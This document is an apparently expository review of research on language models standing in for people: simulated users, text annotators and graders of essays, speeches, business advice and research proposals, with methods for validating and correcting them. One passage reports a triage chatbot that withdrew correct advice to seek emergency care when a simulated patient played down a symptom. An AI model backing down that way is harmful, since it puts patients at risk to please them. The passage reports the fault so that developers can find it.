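Simulated users can give about the same average score as real people but different scores on particular groups of tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 of the shop tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rate with a simulated customer would average 50%. With American participants, the average was 45.2%. On the tasks where the agent had failed all five times with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On those where it had succeeded three times out of five (60%),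 it succeeded with only 39.0% of people. Some of the first difference could be luck, since tasks chosen for five straight failures would probably go better on a second attempt with the same simulated customer. Luck is a less likely explanation for the second, because the agent averaged about 68% over all the shop tasks, so a second attempt would probably have raised the 60% rate rather than lowered it.

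The simulated customer also matched some people better than others. Its results were off by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded less often with the latter group. Its score depended on which model simulated the customer, rising from 67.0% to 75.9% when Seshadri and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5.

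### Better prompts and better training

Zhou and colleagues used their own findings to write a prompt telling GPT-5 mini how real users behave. On 50 tasks, some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the researchers' 100-point index. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. In *The Average Patient*, changes to the prompt, larger models and added reasoning all left simulated patients less varied than real ones. Supplying symptom profiles helped, but these had to come from real patients.

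Training on real conversations has worked better, at least when the conversations come from the same task. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people use a chatbot to answer multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They trained GPT-4o on some of these conversations to reproduce the user's next message and choice of answer, then tested it on 159 questions that weren't in the training data. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and people's accuracy on each question, where 1 would be perfect.

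| | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user, before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user, after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulated user greatly overestimated people's scores because it didn't make their mistakes. It also predicted which questions people would get wrong less accurately than the chatbot's own results when it was asked the questions directly, with no user. Training corrected much of this, though for Llama the trained simulated user was only slightly better than the chatbot alone.

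These conversations lost information in a similar way to the medical ones. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 cases where GPT-4o always answered a question correctly by itself but the person using it got it wrong. GPT-4o had given the person the right answer in only 36% of these cases. Most of these users hadn't copied the question, and many had asked a related one that left out an essential detail. A simulated user trained on such messages can learn to leave out essential details too.

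Training a simulated user on real people's messages may not make it more realistic on every task. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that UserLM, a model trained on real people's messages to chatbots, generally behaved more like real users than prompted models did. But on τ-bench, Zhou and colleagues gave a version of UserLM only 62.0 for similarity to people, below most of the ordinary models. It sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer service agent. A team building a medical chatbot would therefore probably need conversations with patients to train its simulated users, and a separate set to check them against.

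A simulated user can reveal a chatbot's faults without being representative of real patients. In one *SIM-UT* conversation, a triage chatbot correctly told the simulated user to seek emergency care, then withdrew the advice when the user played down the symptom without adding any medical information. One such exchange is enough to show developers a fault they need to fix, though only a trial with people could show how many patients would talk a chatbot out of sending them to hospital.

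## Language models in place of human annotators

An annotator has a narrower job than a simulated user, which has to behave like a person for a whole conversation. Annotators read texts one at a time and give each a label from a fixed list, such as "left-wing" or "right-wing" for a sentence about the economy. Researchers then use the labels as data. For example, a political scientist can use a few thousand labelled sentences to test whether the British Conservative Party's manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour's.

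When a language model labels data in place of people, researchers can compare its labels with human ones, but they also need the final analysis to come out as it would have with human labels. The model's labels can agree well with people's and still change the result of the analysis.

### ChatGPT and the crowd workers

Before language models, researchers who needed text labeled mostly used trained annotators, such as research assistants, or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on websites like Amazon's Mechanical Turk. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with both groups on 6,183 tweets and news articles. The tasks included deciding whether a text was relevant to a subject and what stance it took. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers on average. Each ChatGPT label cost less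 than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price on Mechanical Turk.

"Accurate" here meant matching the trained annotators. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which reused the data, lists two annotators per text and follows the earlier study in dropping every text on which they disagreed. Because the trained annotators were right by definition, no result could have shown ChatGPT to be more accurate than they were. The earlier study shows that ChatGPT matched the trained annotators more often than crowd workers did, on texts clear enough for the two trained annotators to agree.

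ChatGPT also had higher intercoder agreement than either group of people. Its agreement was between two runs of the same model, whereas human agreement was between two annotators who chose the same label. Agreement between runs is evidence of reliability but not of validity.

A model can outscore trained annotators only if the correct answers come from a source other than those annotators. According to the summary in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), Petter Törnberg found that GPT-4 outperformed both crowd workers and trained annotators at identifying politicians' parties from their tweets, a task in which the correct answer is a matter of record.

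Language models' advantage over crowd workers has held up. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured how well models and crowd workers agreed with the human coders of 14 published papers, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of annotators. Average agreement was 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the crowd workers, and the models agreed more closely with the coders in 11 of the 14 papers. Both averages are low partly because the paper deliberately included many contested texts.

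### How wrong labels become wrong findings

By 2025, most researchers who wrote about annotation with language models favoured it. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers and found that 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions. More than half of those 85 did not address how to validate the model.

The researchers then measured how model labels affect a study's findings. They took 37 annotation tasks from published social science and had 18 models label the texts with several prompts, which produced 13 million labels. They also wrote 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. For each hypothesis, they ran the same statistical test with the human labels and with each set of model labels. If the two tests led to different conclusions at the usual threshold (p < 0.05), they counted the conclusion from the model's labels as wrong. They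 call this "LLM hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result, but their term also covers honest mistakes.

The table shows how often the conclusions were wrong, in percent.

| Source of labels | False difference | Real difference missed | Real difference reversed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 32 | 4 | 31 |
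| Llama 3.2 1B | 26 | 59 | 16 | 50 |
| Random labels | 8 | 93 | 4 | 53 |

The first column covers hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, and the next two cover hypotheses where they did. The overall risk weights both kinds equally, so for GPT-4o it is (26 + 32 + 4) / 2 = 31%. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size of that difference was off by 41% on average.

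Labels can be nearly all correct and still give a wrong result. Suppose people would call 20% of tweets hostile, both among 1,000 tweets that mention a certain politician and among 1,000 that don't. A model gives the same labels as people except on 50 tweets that mention the politician, which it wrongly labels hostile because the language is heated. It labels 97.5% of the tweets correctly, but its labels show 25% hostility in one group and 20% in the other, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time. If the 50 mistakes were spread evenly over both groups, there would be no false difference. Evenly spread mistakes tend to obscure real differences instead, which may be why the models missed more differences than they created.

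Average accuracy is a weak guide to whether a finding is reliable. In one task, Baumann and colleagues found a model that scored 93% on a standard measure of accuracy, but using its annotations carried a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion.

Some of these wrong conclusions are less serious than they sound. If p is 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with a model's, the study counts an error, although a second team of human annotators could easily have caused the same change. False differences were most common, at nearly 70%, when the human result was close to the significance threshold. But errors were still frequent far from it, so borderline cases don't fully explain them. The models are also old by now, with none newer than 2025. Larger models did better in the study, though moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered Llama's risk only from 37% to 32%.

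The paper also reports that the risk doesn't depend on how well human annotators agree with one another. The evidence for this is thin because the researchers had removed texts that annotators disagreed about, which left only five tasks with an agreement score below the maximum.

Dishonest researchers can also exploit the freedom to choose a model and prompt. Using only the combinations in the study, they could have produced a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed none. Limiting the choice to the seven best models lowered this to 70%. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers commit to a model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

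### The alternative annotator test

Human annotators also disagree with each other, so a model that matches the majority label on 80% of texts may be better or worse than another human annotator. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a test to find out which. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 randomly chosen texts.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe have labelled the same 100 tweets, and so has a model. The test works as follows.

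1. Leave out Ana. For each tweet, work out how many of the remaining annotators, Ben and Chloe, agree with the model, and how many agree with Ana.
2. Find the share of tweets on which the model did at least as well as Ana, and the share on which Ana did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than Ana's share minus an allowance, written ε, for the model's lower cost.
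4. Repeat the process for Ben and for Chloe, and correct for having run several tests.
5. If the model passes against at least half of the annotators, conclude that it can replace them.

In symbols, the model passes against Ana if the data support

$$\rho_{\text{model}} > \rho_{\text{Ana}} - \varepsilon$$

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. This lets a model fall furthest behind experts, on the reasoning that experts cost so much that researchers may accept a somewhat worse substitute.

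The allowance can decide the result. Suppose that, out of 100 tweets, the model does at least as well as Ana on 85 and Ana does at least as well as the model on 90, which puts her 5 points ahead. That is enough tweets to establish that the gap is clearly smaller than the 20 points allowed if Ana is an expert, but too few to establish that it is clearly smaller than the 10 points allowed if she is a crowd worker. In the researchers' experiments, almost every model passed on almost every dataset with an allowance above 30 points, and almost none passed on any dataset with an allowance below 5 points.

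### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024. Two couldn't process images, so they were tested on two fewer datasets. The table shows how many models passed when given only the task instructions.

| Task | Annotators | Allowance | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Opinions on aspects of a restaurant | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
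| Framing of climate articles | 4 skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions (images) | 6 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Relationship between two words | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes (images) | 50 crowd workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |
| Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
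| Better of two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |

Models passed in 25 of 56 cases overall, but in only 2 of the 18 with expert annotators, even though the allowance was largest there. The experts' tasks may have been harder. When the researchers also tried other techniques, such as including a few labelled examples in the prompt, at least one model passed on every dataset except the MT-Bench chatbot conversations.

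The overall result for a task can hide large differences within it. When annotating skin lesions, every model passed on colour features but struggled with shape features such as symmetry, so a clinic that needed both couldn't rely on the overall result.

When the models rated summaries without examples in the prompt, Mistral 7B most often did at least as well as an expert, even though its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. Its advantage came from one quality, consistency with the original article, for which the experts gave 5 out of 5 in 89% of cases. Mistral also gave mostly fives, while the other models gave a five about 30% of the time. Calderon and colleagues describe an adjustment for such lopsided labels that gives the rarer ones more weight.

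### Mistakes that people and models share

The alternative annotator test compares a model's labels with the other annotators' labels, not with correct answers, so a model that always gives the majority label gets the best possible score. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe all label a sarcastic "great job, minister" as praise. A model that recognizes the sarcasm scores lower on that tweet than one that makes the same mistake they did. If sarcasm is common in the tweets, the more accurate model could fail the test.

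More annotators won't help if they tend to make the same mistake. Researchers can find such a mistake only by checking the labels against another source, such as a specialist's review or a fact on record. Careless annotators cause a different problem, because a model can pass by outdoing people whose labels were never good enough to use. Calderon and colleagues therefore want researchers to report who the annotators were and how well they agreed.

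A model can also pass the test and still lead the study to a wrong conclusion, as Baumann and colleagues found when they compared test results with their own measure of risk. In the example of the 50 wrongly labelled tweets, the model could easily outperform an individual annotator and still create a false difference between the groups.

### When each person labels only a few texts

The test compares the model with each annotator separately, which is difficult if hundreds of people have labelled a few texts each or if the dataset doesn't record who they were. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for such cases. It needs at least three human labels per text, but it doesn't matter whose they are.

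In the new test, the researcher draws a random sample of texts, each with three human labels, and measures how well the labels agree. The researcher then replaces one human label for each text with the model's and measures agreement again. After repeating this hundreds of times, the researcher checks whether the replacement lowers agreement by more than an allowance, normally 10% of the disagreement among the human labels. For example, if Krippendorff's alpha is 0.60 for three people, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by 0.04, to 0.56.

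Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the standard prompt, 71 of the 201 combinations of model and dataset passed, and with the best prompt for each, 95 did. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets. Models could fail even when people agreed closely. On a dataset about loneliness, the human labels had an alpha of 0.90, but swapping in a model's label lowered it to 0.61 at best, and no model passed.

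One dataset of small photographs has known correct labels, so the researchers could check the test's verdicts against them. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but most annotation tasks have no known correct labels, and Omar and colleagues say their test can't detect errors that people and models share.

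In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when human agreement (alpha) fell below 0.1, because there was so little agreement left for it to reduce. The researchers therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. They also examined chatbot safety ratings from annotators in 13 overlapping groups, defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when all the annotators were pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

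### Correcting a model's labels

If a researcher only needs a total or an average, the model doesn't have to be as accurate as a human annotator. The researcher can have people label a random subsample, use their labels to estimate how far off the model's total or average is, and subtract that error.

Suppose a model labels 10,000 texts and marks 30% of them positive. People then label a random 500 of the texts. On those 500, the model marked 31% positive and people marked 25%, so the model's figure was 6 points too high. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 texts is 30 − 6 = 24%.

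In general, let $m_i$ be 1 if the model marks text $i$ positive and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h_i$ be the same for people. With $N$ texts in total and $n$ that people labelled,

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - m_j) = 0.30 + (0.25 - 0.31) = 0.24$$

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference, and behavioural researchers also use it when models stand in for study participants. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version in which the model's labels carry a weight λ. At λ = 1 it is essentially the estimate above, and at λ = 0 it uses only the 500 human labels. If the weight is fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average no matter how biased the model is.

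"Right" here means matching what people would have said. If the people who label the 500 texts all miss sarcasm, the corrected estimate will contain the same error.

The 500 texts have to be a random sample because the correction assumes that the 6-point error also applies to the other 9,500. If the researcher sent people only the texts the model was least sure about, the error there would probably be larger than usual, and subtracting it would overcorrect. Baumann and colleagues describe a method that allows some texts to have a higher chance of selection than others, as long as every text's chance is known and isn't close to zero. A selected text that had a 1 in 10 chance then counts for ten texts, and one that had a 1 in 50 chance counts for fifty.

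Choosing texts in other ways can reduce the number of human labels needed, but the estimate is then no longer guaranteed to be right on average. To estimate how closely a judge's scores follow people's, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, drew 20 random sets of texts and had people label the one on which several models agreed with the judge about as much as they did overall. This took 32.5% fewer human labels than a single random set to reach the same accuracy.

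### Why noisy differences reduce the saving

In the example, people marked 125 of the 500 texts positive and the model marked 155. Very different models could produce that total of 155. One might correctly mark all 125 and wrongly add 30, while another might miss 50 of them and wrongly add 80. Both models put the share of positive texts 6 percentage points too high, so both lead to an estimate of 24%, but the estimate from the second model is much less certain.

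The uncertainty comes from how much the difference between the human and model labels varies from text to text. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) gives a formula for the part of the variance that comes from having only some human labels. For the share of positive texts, it is

$$\left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{N}\right)s^2$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of $h - m$ over the texts that people labelled. The table shows the resulting margins of error for the share among the 10,000 texts.

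| Method | Wrongly marked positive | Positives missed | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, corrected | 30 | 0 | 24% ± 2.0 |
| Second model, corrected | 80 | 50 | 24% ± 4.3 |
| 500 human labels alone | – | – | 25% ± 3.7 |

Using the second model makes the estimate worse than ignoring it. The model's mistakes mostly cancel out in the total, but each sample of 500 contains a different mixture of them. Lowering the model's weight to about a third would reduce the margin to 3.4 points, barely better than using people alone.

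Another approach is to estimate the model's two error rates separately. The first model catches every positive text and wrongly marks 8% of the negative ones. If 24% of all texts are positive, it should mark 24% + 0.08 × 76%, or about 30%, which matches the share it actually marked. With few human labels, the estimates of these rates are very uncertain. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use the human labels to restrict the rates to a plausible range. This adds a small bias but reduces noise, and their gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

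### How many human labels are enough?

A useful way to plan a study is to ask how many human labels would be needed without any help from a model, and how far the model can reduce that number. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) calls the human-only number that gives the same precision the effective sample size. If it is $n^*$, and the model's labels have a correlation of $r$ with people's, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* shows that even an unlimited supply of model labels can't reduce the number of human labels below

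$$n^*(1 - r^2)$$

In its worked example, a researcher wants the precision of 200 human labels and $r^2$ is 0.7. With 2,000 model labels, the researcher needs only 65 human labels. Adding more model labels could not reduce that number below 60.

The saving shrinks quickly as the correlation falls. An $r^2$ of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84. At a correlation of 0.5, $r^2$ is 0.25 and the researcher still needs at least 150 human labels out of 200. In the earlier example, $r^2$ is about 0.74 for the first model and 0.13 for the second, so the second could save at most 13% of the human labels. If the model's labels are unrelated to the human ones, there is no saving, and the sample-size formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) become the ordinary ones for human data.

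Researchers first have to estimate the correlation from a pilot study, and if that estimate is too high, the main study will be less precise than planned. They can save a little more by having people annotate a larger share of the kinds of text on which the model is weak. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* puts this extra saving at up to 12.9% when $r^2$ is 0.8 for one kind of text and 0.1 for another, but only about 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3.

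Adding more models is unlikely to have the same effect as adding more people. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors can be so similar that a large panel is worth only a few independent votes.

*Paying for Too Many Tokens?* (2026) tested samples of 80 to 500 human labels on two collections of 1,000 videos each. On the first collection, estimates based on 80 labels varied a lot from one random sample to the next. With 200 labels, they were much more stable, and the 95% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time. The paper concludes that 100 to 200 human labels are enough for reasonably stable estimates. For the separate question of whether a model can replace an annotator, Omar and colleagues also arrived at about 100 texts, but only for models that passed with 300.

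These numbers are too small for many social science questions. A researcher comparing two groups of texts needs enough labels in each, and needs far more to detect a small difference than a large one. Corrections were less impressive when Baumann and colleagues tested them on their 2,361 hypotheses. When they mixed human and model labels without correction, they found false differences 30% to 38% of the time. One correction reduced this to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But corrected estimates missed real differences more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by as much as 60 percentage points.

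Part of that increase comes from correcting the labels, since uncorrected labels make a result look more certain than it is. It is harder to explain the comparison with human labels alone this way. Using 1,000 human labels and no model gave an overall risk of a wrong conclusion of about 20%, lower on average than any method that used model labels. The models' labels probably didn't match people's closely enough on many of these tasks to add much information. The researchers also emphasise that 100 human labels alone gave false differences only about 10% of the time, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because such a small sample rarely shows a significant difference and even random labels gave false ones only 8% of the time. They found that labels from a strong model could reduce the overall risk when very few human labels were available.

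## Grading essays, speeches and research proposals

Graders give marks on a scale rather than picking labels from a list as annotators do, and those marks often have consequences. A model can put a class's essays in the right order and still fail students whom their teacher would have passed.

Testing companies used software to grade essays long before language models. In 1999, the GMAT, an admission test for business schools, replaced one of the two people who graded each essay with a program called e-rater. These programs measured features such as grammar, vocabulary and organisation, and learned how much weight to give each feature from essays that people had already graded. The main argument for accepting them was that they agreed with a human grader about as closely as two human graders agreed with each other.

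A school that accepts the differences between two teachers' grades has little reason to reject a program whose grades differ from theirs by no more than that. But high overall agreement can hide mistakes that all affect one group, as with the mislabelled tweets about one politician. If a tenth of the essays are by students writing in a second language, a model could take a mark off each of those essays and still match the teachers on the other 90%.

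### Perfect correlation and wrong marks

Researchers often report the correlation between a model's marks and people's, which measures whether the two rise and fall together. The correlation does not depend on how harshly the model marks or how widely its marks are spread. In this invented example, a teacher and two models mark five essays out of 20, and the pass mark is 10.

| Essay | Teacher | Model A | Model B |
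|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 13 | 10 | 14 |
| 5 | 14 | 11 | 16 |

Both models' marks have a correlation of exactly 1 with the teacher's. Model A's marks are three marks too low, so it fails three students whom the teacher passed. Model B has the right average but doubles the gaps between essays, so it fails one student and gives the best essay two marks too many. Either model is adequate if the school only wants to choose the best essay for a prize.

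A school that knew about these patterns could correct one model by adding three marks and the other by halving the gaps. Real judges can be harder to correct, because how harshly they grade may depend on who or what wrote the text.

### Debate speeches by people and machines

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used 631 debate speeches averaging about 600 words. IBM had collected them to evaluate Project Debater, its system for debating against people. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, which IBM transcribed from recordings. Six automated methods produced the rest. One used GPT-2, an early language model, and two others combined arguments that people had written.

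Fifteen experienced raters had marked each speech from 1 to 5 for how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech on its topic. The researchers gave 23 language models nearly the same instructions. In pairs of human raters who had marked at least 50 speeches in common, they then replaced one rater with a model and compared the kappas, which measure agreement beyond chance. Some models agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other, and Alibaba's Qwen 72B agreed with them more closely.

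The researchers also compared each model's ranking of all the speeches with the ranking by average human mark. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters matched the human ranking poorly, and larger ones generally did better. But the models that ranked speeches most like people did not always give the most similar marks. Llama 3.1 70B ranked the speeches more like people did than Llama 3.1 8B, but had a lower kappa, probably because the 8B model's marks were distributed more like people's.

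The stronger models tended to give lower marks than people did, but the gap was not the same for all speeches. Qwen 72B gave the human speeches an average of about 4, much as people did. It gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than people gave them. Adding a fixed amount to all its marks would therefore bring the marks for the GPT-2 speeches closer to those people gave, but make the marks for the human speeches too high.

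Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong models are more decisive and exaggerate the difference between good and bad sources. They also note that averaging 15 people's marks smooths out extremes. Averaging narrows the spread of marks from speech to speech but doesn't change the average for a whole group of speeches, so it can't have produced the gap of nearly two points on the GPT-2 speeches. A mark of 1.5 is a poor prediction of what the 15 raters gave those speeches, even though some people might think it fair.

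The researchers then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, two on each topic, and gave them to the best judge from each of five model families. All five rated GPT-4.1's speeches above the human experts' speeches. The judges included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, which come from other companies, so a preference for their own writing can't fully explain the result.

Sternlicht and colleagues see the result as a sign that models may now argue as well as expert debaters or better. But no people rated the new speeches, and the evidence that the judges were reliable came from much older machine writing. The comparison may also be unfair to the debaters, because it compares transcripts of their speech with prose written to be read. When the researchers analysed Llama 3.3 70B's explanations of its marks, GPT-4.1's speeches stood out as the clearest and most coherent, and speech can easily lose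 those qualities when it is transcribed.

### Why a model can agree with graders better than they agree with each other

In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) tested a model as a grader of business advice. They recruited 47 professionals, who wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on, such as a staffing decision in Germany that must involve the works council. Six AI systems answered every question, and two experts graded each answer without knowing which system had written it. The experts marked each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, checked it against a list of 5 to 10 requirements and ranked the six answers. This took about five hours per question.

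DeepSeek v4-Pro, acting as the AI judge, did the same job as the experts. Arnal and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For the rankings by preference, tau was 0.34 between two experts and 0.47 between the model and an expert. Without ties, these values mean that two experts would order a given pair of answers the same way about 67% of the time, and the model and an expert about 73%.

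The model easily meets the standard that testing companies applied to essay software. It also ranked the six systems in the same order as the experts, but its average marks were further apart than theirs.

| System | Experts' average mark | Model's average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 |
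| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 |

The model and the experts both gave an average mark of 3.65, but the gap between the best and worst systems was 1.82 points on the model's marks and 1.10 on the experts'. The model therefore exaggerated the gap by about two thirds, much as Model B did in the essay example. It was stricter than the experts on the checklists, where it scored Fable 5 lower by 1 point out of 100 and Mistral Large by 11. A company that required an average mark of at least 3 would accept Mistral Large on the experts' marks and reject it on the model's.

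Arnal and colleagues call the model's high correlation an artefact of its more variable marks. That can't be the full explanation, because stretching every mark by the same factor leaves a correlation unchanged. A more important reason is that individual experts are noisy. Suppose each expert's mark combines an opinion that experts share with a personal component that is unrelated from one expert to the next. The correlation between two experts' marks, $r$, is then the share of the variation that comes from the shared opinion. A judge that captured the shared opinion perfectly, with no personal component at all, would have a correlation with each expert of

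$$\sqrt{r} = \sqrt{0.29} \approx 0.54$$

where 0.29 is the correlation between two experts' marks in the study. The judge doesn't have to be anywhere near perfect to beat 0.29. If its correlation with the shared opinion were only 0.7, its correlation with each expert would be 0.7 × 0.54, or about 0.38.

Comparing the model with the average of the two experts raised tau further, from 0.47 to 0.54. This fits the explanation, because averaging cancels some of what is particular to each expert's judgment. The wide gaps between systems could then come from the model applying one consistent preference to all 413 questions. That would make its rankings steadier than any one expert's, but it might still be wrong about how much better one system is than another.

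Beating the experts' agreement with one another is therefore an easy test when they disagree a lot and a much harder one when they agree closely. The result also comes from a single judge model, and the published comparison covers only answers written by AI. Experts also wrote answers to 33 of the questions, and the human graders preferred the expert's answer to all six AI answers 74% of the time. The study doesn't report whether the judge model would have agreed.

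### Human drafts in eighth place

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, did include human writing. They recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI papers to compare drafts of literature reviews, which summarise the research on a topic. Each expert saw two drafts on a topic from their own area, with the names hidden and the order random. They chose the better draft on four specific qualities and on overall usefulness to a researcher, and could also call a tie or reject both. The study collected about 3,000 judgements of drafts written by people and by nine AI systems.

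The experts ranked the human drafts first on all five questions. They picked a clear winner in 904 comparisons between an AI draft and a human draft, and the AI draft won 208 of them (23%). When Qwen3-235B judged 500 of the comparisons, it ranked the human drafts eighth out of ten on all five questions.

The ratings are on an Elo scale, so they convert into expected win rates. On overall usefulness, the experts' ratings put the human drafts 220 points ahead of the best AI system, GPT-5.2, which means a human draft should win about 78% of the time. The judge's ratings put GPT-5.2 ahead by 2,180 points, which, taken literally, means a human draft would win about once in 280,000 comparisons. Five hundred comparisons are too few to estimate such odds, and the judge wasn't allowed to call ties, which probably spread the ratings further apart. The 2,180-point gap mostly reflects how rarely the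 judge chose the human draft.

Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.467 between the judge's and the experts' rankings for overall usefulness. The correlation calculated from the published ratings is 0.64, perhaps because the researchers used the smaller sample. Without the human drafts, the correlation for the remaining nine systems, all of them AI, is 0.97, so nearly all of the disagreement was about the human drafts. A team that had validated the judge only on AI writing would have missed this disagreement and had good reason to trust the judge.

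On some of the questions, agreement between judges on individual comparisons gave little indication that AI and human results would differ. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which two judges chose the same draft.

| Question | Two experts | Expert and model | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 83 | 59 | 78 |
| Support for claims | 56 | 55 | 75 |
| Structure | 64 | 60 | 75 |
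| Research suggestions | 56 | 62 | 74 |
| Overall usefulness | 86 | 61 | 75 |

On support for claims and research suggestions, the model agreed with an expert about as often as another expert did, or more often, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the model received half credit whenever the expert had no preference. A researcher applying the old essay standard could have accepted the model on these two questions and then found the human drafts in eighth place on both. On overall usefulness, the model's 61% agreement is clearly too low, since experts agreed with one another 86% of the time.

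Qwen3 agreed with DeepSeek-V3.2 (last column) far more than with the experts, which suggests a shared preference more than random error. Zhao and colleagues think models give high scores to fluent, well-formatted text and too little weight to whether a review organises its field usefully. The results for speeches fit this, since the same kind of judge scored GPT-2's clumsy writing harshly and GPT-4.1's writing generously. The judges seem to prefer the style of recent models, rather than machine-written text in general. The experts may also have been biased, because they could sometimes have recognised a human draft by its style even with the name hidden.

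The judge agreed more closely with the experts when it was given some of their verdicts. This version, called LitJudge, is given a few earlier comparisons with a similar topic or structure, along with research suggestions taken from human drafts. Its correlation with the experts' ranking rose from 0.467 to 0.792 on overall usefulness and from 0.430 to 0.842 on research suggestions. LitJudge also did better than a version given the same number of randomly chosen examples.

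Part of the gain may come simply from learning to favour human drafts. The original judge's big mistake was its treatment of those drafts, and a judge given suggestions from them as examples of good work could correct that mistake without getting better at judging anything else. Zhao and colleagues recommend LitJudge for development and for sorting drafts, but advise against using it to replace expert review.

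### Choosing between research proposals

A research proposal is harder to grade than a finished review because nobody has done the work yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined whether language models could predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. If they could, an AI system that generates hundreds of ideas could also discard the weak ones without taking up researchers' time.

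Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all of the proposals, so a preference for AI writing over human writing can't affect the results. Ten safety researchers scored 135 of them from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading each proposal. At first, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, another researcher agreed only 53% of the time, little better than chance.

The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Recordings of the discussions suggest that in 17% of cases one person had simply misread the proposal. In 23%, the two had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently.

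To get clearer cases, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs where one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. To estimate how well another expert would do, they took scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the first one. The preferences implied by these scores matched the correct answer 77% of the time, or 83% on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

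The models scored between about 41% and 60%. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, at its highest reasoning effort. With 92 pairs, its 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing, and at low effort it scored 48%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50%, although both were among the most capable models available at the time.

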